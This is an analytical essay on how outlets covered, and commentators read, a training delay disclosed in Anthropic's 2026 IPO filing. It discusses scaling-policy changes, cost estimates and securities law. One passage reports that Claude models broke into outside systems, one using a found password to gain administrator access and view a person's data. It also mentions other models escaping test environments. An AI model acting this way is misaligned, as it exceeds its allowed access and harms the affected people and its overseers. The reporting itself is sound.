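At 9:13 a.m. Eastern time on 26 October, Fox Business posted Revell's *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO* (2026), which presented the filing mainly as a look at the company's finances. CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO as it competes for AI dominance* followed within half an hour and highlighted Anthropic's revenue, which had grown from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) described the listing as a test of whether the AI boom can deliver profits. Later in the week, The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) also treated the filing as a business story.

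Writing for SiliconANGLE, Dotson (2026) reported in *Anthropic files S-1 paperwork for blockbuster AI IPO* that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Radar Digital explained that the loss came mainly from accounting adjustments to convertible debt, with no immediate cash cost. Mowshowitz went further and called the company profitable, because it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half.

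Other outlets led with the filing's warnings of danger. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) picked out five warnings for Fortune. The first was that Anthropic's models might go rogue or cause a catastrophe, possibly one too costly for the whole insurance industry to cover. The second was about political risk, mostly from the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September.

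The Associated Press's *Anthropic Files for Potentially the Biggest IPO Ever* (2026) covered the size of the offering and Amodei's warning that AI could threaten humanity. The trade publication SecurityWeek ran the story under that headline, although its computer security readers might have been more interested in a company delaying a training run to prevent theft.

Some outlets focused on the length of the risk section. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) rounded it down, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gave a more exact figure, and Nolan counted about 94. A page count shows that Anthropic listed many risks, but not which ones had already affected the company.

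| Outlet and date | Subject of the headline | Word for the delay | Length and reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar Digital, 26 October | The IPO and the delay | "Delay" | More than a month; to protect model weights and intellectual property |
| Hindustan Times, 26 October | The delay and the security incidents | "Pause" in the headline, "delays" in the picture caption | "Month-long"; no reason in the headline |
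| EconoTimes, 19 November | The delay | "Delayed" | More than a month; to protect model weights |
| Revell, Fox Business, 26 October | SEC paperwork for the IPO | None in the headline | – |
| CBS News, 26 October | The IPO and competition in AI | None in the headline | – |
| AFP, 26 October | Sales and AI risks | None in the headline | – |
| Dotson, SiliconANGLE, 26 October | SEC paperwork for the IPO | None in the headline | – |
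| Nolan, Fortune, 26 October | Human extinction, the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation | None in the headline | – |
| Associated Press, 26 October | A record IPO and the risk to humanity | None in the headline | – |
| ABC News, 27 October | The length of the risk section | None in the headline | – |
| The Irish Times, 31 October | Three numbers about the company | None in the headline | – |

Few editors led with the delay, though their articles may have mentioned it further down. This was probably because Anthropic gave no date, model name or cost, the delay harmed no one, and it was a small item in a very long filing. Mowshowitz read the filing closely and still left the delay out of his ten main takeaways, one of which was that Anthropic had played down its willingness to pay for safety.

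Headlines for the same story also varied. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* (2026) appears to be the AFP story with the headline's two subjects reversed. CBS News gave its first story a second, more cheerful headline, *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"*.

### Two versions of the same delay

Radar Digital and EconoTimes agreed on the main facts but put them in very different company.

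Radar Digital began with the delay and then described the four incidents in which Claude models had entered outside systems. In one of them, an early version of a model found a stored password and used it to get administrator privileges on someone else's system, which let it reach more credentials, change settings and look at one person's data. The article then reported the suspension of some tests and reinforcement learning environments, and then the financial results. A reader would learn that Anthropic had taken an expensive precaution and that its testing had recently gone wrong.

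EconoTimes covered the filing's warnings on 30 October in *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026). The same reporter, Elias Mercer, wrote about the delay in November but left out the incidents and the pause that followed. He instead discussed the delay alongside the directors' public-benefit duties, the trust that elects some of the board, and Amodei's September essay on building AI with safeguards. He also quoted a 2003 piece by Amodei in *The California Tech*, which warned scientists against becoming "amoral technicians". Nothing in the November article contradicts the filing, but a reader who saw nothing else would get a rather flattering picture of the company.

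The November article also came out after trading had begun. Another EconoTimes story had already reported that the shares opened 34% above the offering price. Investors who bought at $83 could not have learned about the delay from the November article before they bought, although Anthropic had disclosed it in the prospectus weeks earlier. The article's date could also mislead later readers into thinking the delay was new in November.

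### Where "halt" came from

The origin of the phrase "training halt" is unclear. None of the headlines in the table contains it. The closest is Hindustan Times' "month-long AI training pause", and "halt" may have started as a paraphrase of that or a similar headline.

In coverage of the filing, Dotson used the word "halt" to explain that Amodei's September appeal had asked the industry to slow down rather than halt. Someone skimming several articles could mistakenly apply the word to Anthropic's own training, but there is no evidence that the phrase began this way.

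"Halt" is misleading for the delayed run, since neither Radar Digital nor EconoTimes mentioned a run that had started and then stopped. The word suits the summer pause better, because Anthropic stopped using some reinforcement learning environments.

The Hindustan Times headline makes it easy to mistake the two events for one. "Month-long" must refer to the pretraining delay, because Anthropic said only that the other pause lasted "several weeks". But "pause" is a more natural word for what happened to the reinforcement learning environments. The headline then mentions security failures involving four models, so many readers would assume that Anthropic stopped training for a month because its models had broken into other people's systems.

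This was probably loose wording and not a misunderstanding of the filing. The picture caption on the same page has "AI training delays", which suggests that the editors treated "pause" and "delay" as synonyms. They also listed the training and the security failures as separate items. Still, three corrections are needed:

- The delay lasted more than a month, so "month-long" is slightly too short.
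- It affected pretraining for one new frontier model, whereas "AI training pause" could mean all of Anthropic's training.
- It was a precaution against theft, and Anthropic did not present it as a response to the four incidents.

"Pause" became even more ambiguous over the autumn. On 1 September, Axios used "paused" in a headline about the reinforcement learning environments. In October, Hindustan Times used "pause" for the pretraining delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) then used it for the postponement that Amodei announced on 30 November. Anyone who searches for Anthropic's "pause" now has to check an article's date to know which event it covers.

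### What a general reader would have learned

The headlines covered Anthropic's rapid sales growth, the possibility that its IPO would be the biggest ever, its feud with the Pentagon, and its belief that its technology might endanger humanity. Most of this matters more to an investor than a delay of more than a month to one training run, but the headlines left out how the company had behaved when safety and speed conflicted.

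The delay is more informative than the warnings about extinction, because Anthropic gave up time on a frontier model. A company risks little by warning investors about a catastrophe, and lawyers encourage it to list anything that might go wrong. Dotson quoted a passage in which Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models. Unless a report also mentions the delay, its readers would not know that Anthropic had recently held up this kind of work.

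Leaving out the delay also affects how readers see the Pentagon dispute. The government had labelled Anthropic a security risk, and the company was challenging the label in court. Readers who knew about the delay would have known that Anthropic had put off training a model to protect it from thieves, who could include foreign governments. The delay doesn't settle the dispute, which was about how the military could use Claude, but it makes the company's relationship to national security look less one-sided.

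A smaller problem was the order of events. Dotson wrote that AI models had repeatedly broken out of their test environments "since" Amodei's September appeal, but linked to a July story about OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face. Further troubling reports appeared in October, but the break-ins that led Anthropic to pause tests and reinforcement learning also happened before the appeal.

### What Anthropic said to reporters

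Neither Radar Digital nor EconoTimes quoted a spokesperson on the delay, and neither mentioned asking Anthropic for comment. Where Radar Digital attributes statements to Anthropic, such as that it had notified the people affected by the incidents, it seems to be summarising the prospectus. The public account of the delay therefore came from a document written by the company and its lawyers, with no follow-up questions about the date or the model.

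US securities law gave Anthropic a reason to be careful. Between the public filing and the day the SEC declares it effective, a company may talk to investors, but most written offers of its shares must take the form of a prospectus. An interview that promotes the shares can count as an offer, and the company may have to file it with the SEC. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO, and Google added the text to its prospectus.

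These rules would not have stopped Anthropic from repeating what it had already told investors, but adding new details would have been riskier. If an executive had named the delayed model to one reporter, investors could have asked why that information wasn't in the prospectus, and the company might have had to amend the filing. Anthropic may also have withheld details to avoid helping attackers or competitors, so its silence can't be attributed to the law alone.

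EconoTimes reported that, on the first day of trading, Amodei said Anthropic would not let business or political pressure set the pace of AI development. This was a general promise, and he did not use it to explain the delayed run.

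## What the delay is taken to show about Anthropic

Commentators have written little about the delay itself, but a lot about the prospectus as a whole and about whether Anthropic puts safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Most interpretations of the delay come from this broader commentary. The delay could show one or more of four things: that Anthropic gives up speed for security, that it guards its property like any other company, that it does far too little, or that it is cautious at shareholders' expense.

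### Speed given up for security

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter post from July 2026, comes closest to the favourable view. Anthropic had just warned that the world might need to pause AI development, in the same week that it announced its plan to sell shares. The post argues that this was not hypocrisy, because Anthropic had paid "a real and continuing price" that spring for one of its safety positions. Nobody outside the company knew about the delay yet, but it fits the argument well. Anthropic held up a frontier model although no known theft had forced it to, and then said nothing in public for some time. A company looking for good publicity would probably have disclosed the delay sooner, and somewhere other than in its risk factors.

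A delay is better evidence of a company's priorities if it was voluntary, so it matters whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required this one.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied training to safeguards. In version 2.2 (2025), the company committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptably low. These measures were grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and more dangerous models required a higher level, with stronger security for their weights. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) still shows the ASL-3 controls it was planning in October 2024, including files of fake weights that would expose an intruder who opened them.

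When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February, it presented the rewrite as keeping what had worked and improving the rest, but the new version dropped the general commitment. In the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

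An Anthropic insider defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The insider expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned from the start that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

| Version | In effect from | Change most relevant to delays or weight security |
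|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Kept that commitment, but made the ASL-3 requirements less prescriptive |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaced the general commitment with company plans, industry recommendations and promises to delay in certain competitive situations |
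| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Made it clearer that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research |

Version 3.4 was still the current one on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026).

Anthropic now promises less security for its own model weights than it recommends to the industry. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the company promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, or could automate AI research, it recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth of RAND's five levels, which should stop most operations by the leading state hackers. For its own models that could automate AI research, Anthropic plans ambitious security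 research and detailed logging of its AI development, but does not commit to a particular security level.

It promises to delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
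- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither seems to fit the delayed run. As late as 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner (2026) noticed in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this statement was missing from the next amendment. Even if the delayed model was going to cross the threshold, Anthropic would have needed clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that its rivals were very safe, and it is hard to see how it could have had either.

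Version 2.2 applied until 24 February 2026, and a delay before then might have been mandatory if Anthropic expected the new model to need a higher set of safeguards. But the delay more likely happened in spring, so it was probably voluntary. Anthropic published the clarification about voluntary pauses on 2 April, around the time its security team began the company-wide effort described in the August post. It said that readers' questions had prompted the wording, and the timing may be a coincidence.

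The prospectus also contains a reason why Anthropic may have become more worried about theft. In the first amendment, filed on 2 November, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, as Rijo reported. In a second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones.

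To meet this part of the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities progressing twice as fast as it would expect without much help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest rate it has sustained without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that progress would accelerate further if the trend continued. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one year, so it squares the yearly growth factor of computing power and efficiency combined. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the combined measure grows 9-fold. At the doubled rate, it would grow 81-fold.

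The judgement was close. Zinner notes that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

A thief who copies a model normally lacks the staff who know how to build the next one. If the stolen model can do much of their work, the thief needs them less, and one theft could speed up a rival's progress for years. Anthropic also told investors that it had previously recognised an acceleration only after it had happened. If it can't count on noticing when a model becomes dangerous in a thief's hands, it makes sense to finish the defences before pretraining starts. I think this is the best argument for the delay, though Anthropic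 has not said that it reasoned this way.

Critics can answer that some of the security work was overdue. In October 2024, Anthropic was already planning to remove standing high-privilege access to its weights. In August 2026, it reported only that it had cut the number of accounts with such access. The 2024 plans were explicitly non-binding and the company has grown a great deal since, but part of the delay may have been spent finishing work planned about 18 months earlier. Waiting was still better than starting the run with that work undone, but Anthropic deserves less credit for it than it would for going beyond the plan.

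### Ordinary protection of a business asset

Nobody seems to have published this view of the delay itself, though people have said similar things about Anthropic's other safety decisions. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, published on techtrenches.dev in June 2026 by a software engineer, repeated his earlier claim that being a "responsible AI company" was always a market position. It mentioned others who thought Anthropic's warnings were meant to hold back competitors or raise its valuation, but did not make that claim itself, because a sequence of dates can't show what anyone intended.

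Commercial interests could explain the delay. Anthropic sells access to its models, and a competitor with a copy of the weights could offer the same thing without having paid for the training. Anthropic gave protecting its weights and intellectual property as a reason for the delay. It also has large customers to reassure, since companies that send confidential data to Claude care how well Anthropic protects its systems. According to Rijo, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months to the end of September, and about 250 brought in more than $10 million. EconoTimes reported that Amodei has argued AI companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety.

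Anthropic's May 2025 policy gives this view some support. The company explained why ASL-3 security didn't need to stop sophisticated insiders. With biological weapons, it saw the danger as many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards, than through theft. With models that automate research, its main worry was sabotage by the models themselves. If stolen weights added so little to the risk of catastrophe, commercial loss looks like the better reason to protect them.

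But that reasoning applied to 2025 models. Anthropic now recommends much stronger security for models that could help design new weapons or automate research, and it explicitly lists theft of the weights as a danger.

Anthropic's description of the delay is weak evidence of its motive, because a prospectus is supposed to be about investors. Even a delay made entirely for the public's sake would appear there as a cost to the business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. In such a document, Anthropic might have explained what a thief could do with the model.

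Suppose the motive was purely commercial. The defences would work just as well, since a blocked network connection stops a spy whatever the reason for blocking it. The motive matters more for how much security a company buys. Let C(s) be the cost of security level s, including lost time, and p(s) the probability of theft at that level. Let V be the company's own loss from a theft and H the harm to everyone else. A purely commercial company picks the s that minimises

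C(s) + p(s) · V

whereas the best choice for society minimises

C(s) + p(s) · (V + H).

If H is large, the company will usually stop too early. It will also tend to protect old models less as they lose commercial value, even if they could still help someone build a weapon. So a commercial motive does not reduce the security Anthropic gained from this delay, but it would be a reason to expect too little security in future, particularly when the threat is a foreign intelligence service that has no plans to compete for customers.

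### Too little, with no promise of more

Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic wanted to claim a "Big Mission" while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He complained, among other things, that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as a routine problem, and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. These are judgements on the whole filing, not on the delay.

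They are also easy to misread. If Anthropic is playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, it must be willing to make some. The day before, Mowshowitz had written that the company sometimes does things he greatly appreciates, "including at substantial cost", and that it can be the best of the alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment". Someone with this view could accept that the delay was a real sacrifice and still think it was far from enough.

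His other complaint is that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. He expects it to accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but to make any further step depend on what the rest of the industry does. He describes its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Compared with that plan, delaying one training run by about a month looks minor.

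The filing seems frank compared with an ordinary prospectus, and Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. It seems less frank compared with Amodei's own view of the risk. Nolan reports that he puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, and anyone who takes those odds seriously will find a delay of a month or two very small.

Some critics want all AI laboratories to slow down. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised an open letter asking them to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic in November 2026 for racing towards AI that can build itself. It also cites a Financial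 Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Crossing the policy's research threshold mainly commits the company to more security research, logging, testing and reporting, and doesn't by itself commit it to stop training.

The techtrenches.dev author thinks Anthropic has had no effective commitment to slow down since February. He argues that a promise to slow down only if every other leading developer verifiably does the same "never has to be kept", because one of them never will. That is a fair criticism of the proposal he was writing about, which Anthropic published in June. It is less fair to Anthropic's policy, which includes a promise to delay when the company has a clear lead, whether or not anyone else slows down. But that promise also requires the model to be highly capable, so it may never apply either.

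Amodei rejects calls for a general pause. In a passage that the Associated Press quoted, he says stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great and that developers can make it safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the February rewrite on related grounds, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The techtrenches.dev author was dismayed by the change but called the logic sound.

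That argument is weaker against delays for weight security. Pausing to study alignment may let a less careful rival overtake Anthropic. Pausing to prevent theft may also lose Anthropic some ground, but it makes it harder for that rival to steal Anthropic's best model. A company that cared only about staying ahead might therefore delay training for security too, so the delay is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would slow down for other kinds of safety work. The postponement it announced on 30 November is a better test because, according to Rojas, it was also meant to improve the model's alignment.

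*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection. CA23 thinks Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. But that lead may be less than a month, which is shorter than the delay disclosed in the prospectus. If CA23 is right, Anthropic may have already given up as much time for one security upgrade as it will have for alignment research at the most dangerous moment.

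CA23 also lists points in Anthropic's favour, including that commercial success gives it influence over policy and that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. The delay could also improve competitors' practices, since a rival that reads about it might check its own defences before its next run, but there is no evidence yet that any has.

### A handicap for shareholders

Anthropic gave grounds for this view when it warned investors that safety measures may slow its capability gains compared with competitors. Months earlier, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* had described what could happen if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot. Analysts could decide that Anthropic was slow and "too safe", even if the company still believed it had made the right call, and executives would then face angry investors at quarterly earnings calls.

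The faster AI improves, the more progress a company misses during a delay of fixed length. In Anthropic's example, progress multiplies its combined measure by nine in a normal year, which is a factor of 9^(5/52), or about 1.24, over five weeks. At the doubled rate, the factor is 81^(5/52), or about 1.53. A company that made no progress for five weeks would fall behind by 24% of its starting level in the first case and 53% in the second. Anthropic still made progress, since it could use its chips and researchers for other things, so these figures overstate its loss, but they still suggest that a shareholder should worry more about the next delay than about this one.

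Shareholders also have reasons to want the delay. A theft could cost them much more than a delayed model, because the company would lose exclusive control of a product it had spent heavily to develop. They would also bear much of the cost of a catastrophe, since Anthropic warns that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover one. A shareholder who objects to the delay therefore has to argue that Anthropic overestimated the danger of theft or could have dealt with it without delaying the training run.

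Those who do object have little power to change anything. According to the cover of the S-1, a single Class F share controlled by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. Anthropic disclosed this on the first pages of the document, so investors could have known about it before buying shares.

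Even founders who can't lose a vote might decide against another delay because of financial pressure. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and may need to raise more money to do it. A low share price would make raising money more expensive, and would make it harder to recruit and keep staff who are partly paid in shares.

### Where the readings part

Much of the disagreement is about how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. If the delay held up a flagship model while expensive chips sat idle, it was a serious sacrifice, and shareholders have grounds to complain. The delay looks more like routine maintenance if the chips did other work and the product came out on time, and in that case critics are right to be unimpressed.

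Readers also differ in how far they trust Anthropic's account, which nobody outside the company can check. METR could test the company's claims about accelerating research because it saw the unredacted report. No outside reviewer has published anything comparable about the delayed run, so admirers and sceptics can each assume details that fit their existing views.

Fifteen days after the original filing, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research and was still "evaluating the implications". Less than three weeks later, when its shares were already trading, it postponed another pretraining run.

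## What the delay cost and what outsiders can check

Nobody appears to have published a cost for the delay. EconoTimes reported only the general warning about revenue growth. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gave no figure either. Any estimate is therefore only illustrative, though Anthropic's accounts give some idea of the scale.

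### An illustration

Rijo reported that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, which is about $5.65 billion a month. Over 80% of it came from model versions released in the previous six months. Customers evidently move to new versions quickly, so a late model could cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. But that percentage overstates how much revenue any one release adds, because many of those customers would have kept paying for an older Claude model if the newer one hadn't existed.

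The cost depends on the extra revenue a new model brings in. If R is monthly revenue, u is the fraction by which the model would raise it, and the release slips by m months, Anthropic forgoes

F = u · R · m

With an increase of 10% and a release one month late, F is about $0.57 billion. The 10% is an assumption, and the answer changes in proportion to it:

| Assumed increase in revenue | Forgone if release is one month late | Forgone if two months late |
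|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.11 billion | $0.23 billion |
| 5% | $0.28 billion | $0.57 billion |
| 10% | $0.57 billion | $1.13 billion |
| 20% | $1.13 billion | $2.26 billion |

Anthropic's growth gives a rough check on the assumption. Revenue rose from $11.555 billion in the second quarter to $16.956 billion in the third, or about 13.6% a month. If the delay had pushed all of that growth back by a month, it would have lowered revenue by about 12%, or $0.68 billion a month at third-quarter levels, for as long as the growth continued. This estimate surely overstates the effect of delaying a single model, since some of the growth must have come from new customers for models already on sale.

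The cost also depends on the date. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned about $3.85 billion a month, so losing 10% of that for a month would have cost $0.39 billion.

The delay also cost Anthropic less in profit than in revenue, because running a model for customers costs money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, partly because it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. If serving the new model would have required more short-term capacity, the delay saved some of that expense.

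### Why the true cost could be near zero, or much larger

If Anthropic made up the time later and released the model on the planned date, it lost no sales. It might still have paid for idle computers. If a tenth of the short-term capacity it rented in the third quarter had stood idle for a month, that would have cost about $0.17 billion. But a company that rents extra capacity at a premium is unlikely to leave much of it unused. More likely the chips served customers, ran experiments or did later-stage training on other models, in which case the cost was the difference in value between that work and the postponed run.

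The cost would be much larger if customers had switched to a competitor and stayed. At the third-quarter rate, losing 2% of revenue for a year would cost $1.36 billion, more than twice as much as losing 10% for a month.

Anthropic faced stronger competition in the autumn. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and The Straits Times reported that it soon accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, an expense platform, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to different companies' models, weekly spending on OpenAI's models exceeded spending on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. Constantin reported in October that Anthropic considered the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

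The delayed model's intended release date is unknown. If the model would otherwise have been on sale in September, Anthropic may have lost customers because of the delay, but there are other explanations for the company's weak quarter. Mowshowitz blamed problems with data retention in Fable, users' dislike of several Opus models and the quality of Astra, and mentioned claims of a seasonal dip, but did not blame a late model.

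Some investors also doubted that Astra was a serious threat. They told Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that large companies are slow to change suppliers and that they expected the lead to change hands repeatedly. A LessWrong commenter, RogerDearnaley, wrote under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by a similar amount in the autumn, which would make Anthropic's delay less damaging.

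Anthropic probably gave up more by holding back its Mythos-class models from February to June than by delaying the training run. It already had those models and could have sold them, but it isn't clear that there was a product to sell from the delayed run. According to Constantin, Amodei called the loss from holding the models back "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The share price doesn't help much either. Anthropic estimated on 17 November that the shares would sell for between $70 and $78, and then priced them at $83, so investors who had been told about the delay still paid more than the company had expected. They were buying a fast-growing business and may never have noticed the passage about the delay. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* had argued months earlier that markets reward only the safety decisions they can see. Its main example was that Anthropic's valuation soared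 while SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in 2024 and to 1.7 in 2025. Anthropic has now disclosed one training decision, but investors can't price it without knowing what it cost.

### How far the law makes the disclosure believable

The SEC's rule on risk factors, Item 105, covers material risks. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court treated a fact as material if there was a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A one-month delay might not meet that test by itself, since even $0.57 billion is only about 3% of a quarter's revenue. The rule also doesn't expressly require companies to disclose past events. Anthropic's lawyers may still have had good reason to include the delay.

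Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from misleading them. They normally don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Once they have shown a material error, the company has very little defence, though it can reduce the damages by proving that the shares fell for another reason. Congress protected many company forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in an IPO.

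The directors, the officers who signed the statement, and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can also be liable. They can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true. Rijo counted 22 underwriters on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The underwriters' lawyers had a reason to ask for evidence of the delay, but banks rarely publish what they find in such checks.

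Two court decisions show the danger of telling investors that something might happen when it already has. In 2018, Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let the main part of an investors' lawsuit go ahead. Google had fixed the flaw before Alphabet filed the reports, but the court did not accept that the fix made the omission harmless. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

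Facebook warned in its 2016 annual report that outsiders could misuse its users' data. It already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue over that warning, even though they had not shown that the misuse was already hurting Facebook's business when the report came out. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

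These rulings decided only whether the lawsuits could continue, not whether the companies had misled anyone. Some judges have been more lenient toward companies. In *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), the Sixth Circuit reasoned that investors are unlikely to infer much about a company's present condition from a warning about future harm. But Anthropic is based in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's decisions apply. The investors in the Alphabet and Facebook cases also had to allege that the companies had acted knowingly or recklessly, while IPO buyers suing under Section 11 do not.

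These rulings may well be why Anthropic gave the delay as an example, though that is an inference.

The legal risk makes it very likely that the delay happened. Investors who sued could easily have disproved a false claim from internal schedules and messages, and Anthropic had little to gain from inventing a setback. The legal risk is weaker evidence for the details. If the delay had lasted three weeks instead of more than a month, an investor would struggle to show that the difference was material. Buyers also have no damages to claim under Section 11 unless the shares are worth less than the price they paid or the offering price, whichever is lower.

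The law gives even less reason to believe that the delay was long enough. Anthropic said that it delayed the run to improve its protections, and that would be true even if it ended the delay with half the work unfinished. A court would not ask whether six more weeks would have been wiser. Anthropic also didn't promise that the new safeguards can stop a capable thief. Its stated reason for the delay is partly a statement of belief, which is hard to prove false unless Anthropic didn't hold that belief or left out important facts about its basis, so the competing judgements of its motives remain open.

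### Who could confirm it

An outsider would need four pieces of information to measure the delay: the original start date, the date of the decision to postpone, the actual start date, and what the computers were used for in between. Cloud providers might notice if a large cluster went idle, but they couldn't tell from a busy cluster whether Anthropic had postponed a run. The company's auditor might not know either, because auditors examine financial statements, which don't have to include a late training run. The accounts for the nine months to September were also unaudited.

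The same uncertainty applies to the later postponement. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter, Archimedes, asked how anyone could tell a meaningful pause from the normal cycle of work, in which a developer finishes pretraining some models and moves its computing power to later training. Another, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside would probably speak out if a public promise were a sham. That possibility offers some protection against a completely invented delay, but insiders are much less likely to expose one that was real but cost the company nothing.

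Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company, are in the best position to check. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see that information and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

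According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, though it can make METR remove sensitive details. METR can therefore publish a verdict that Anthropic dislikes, but readers may not be able to see the evidence for it.

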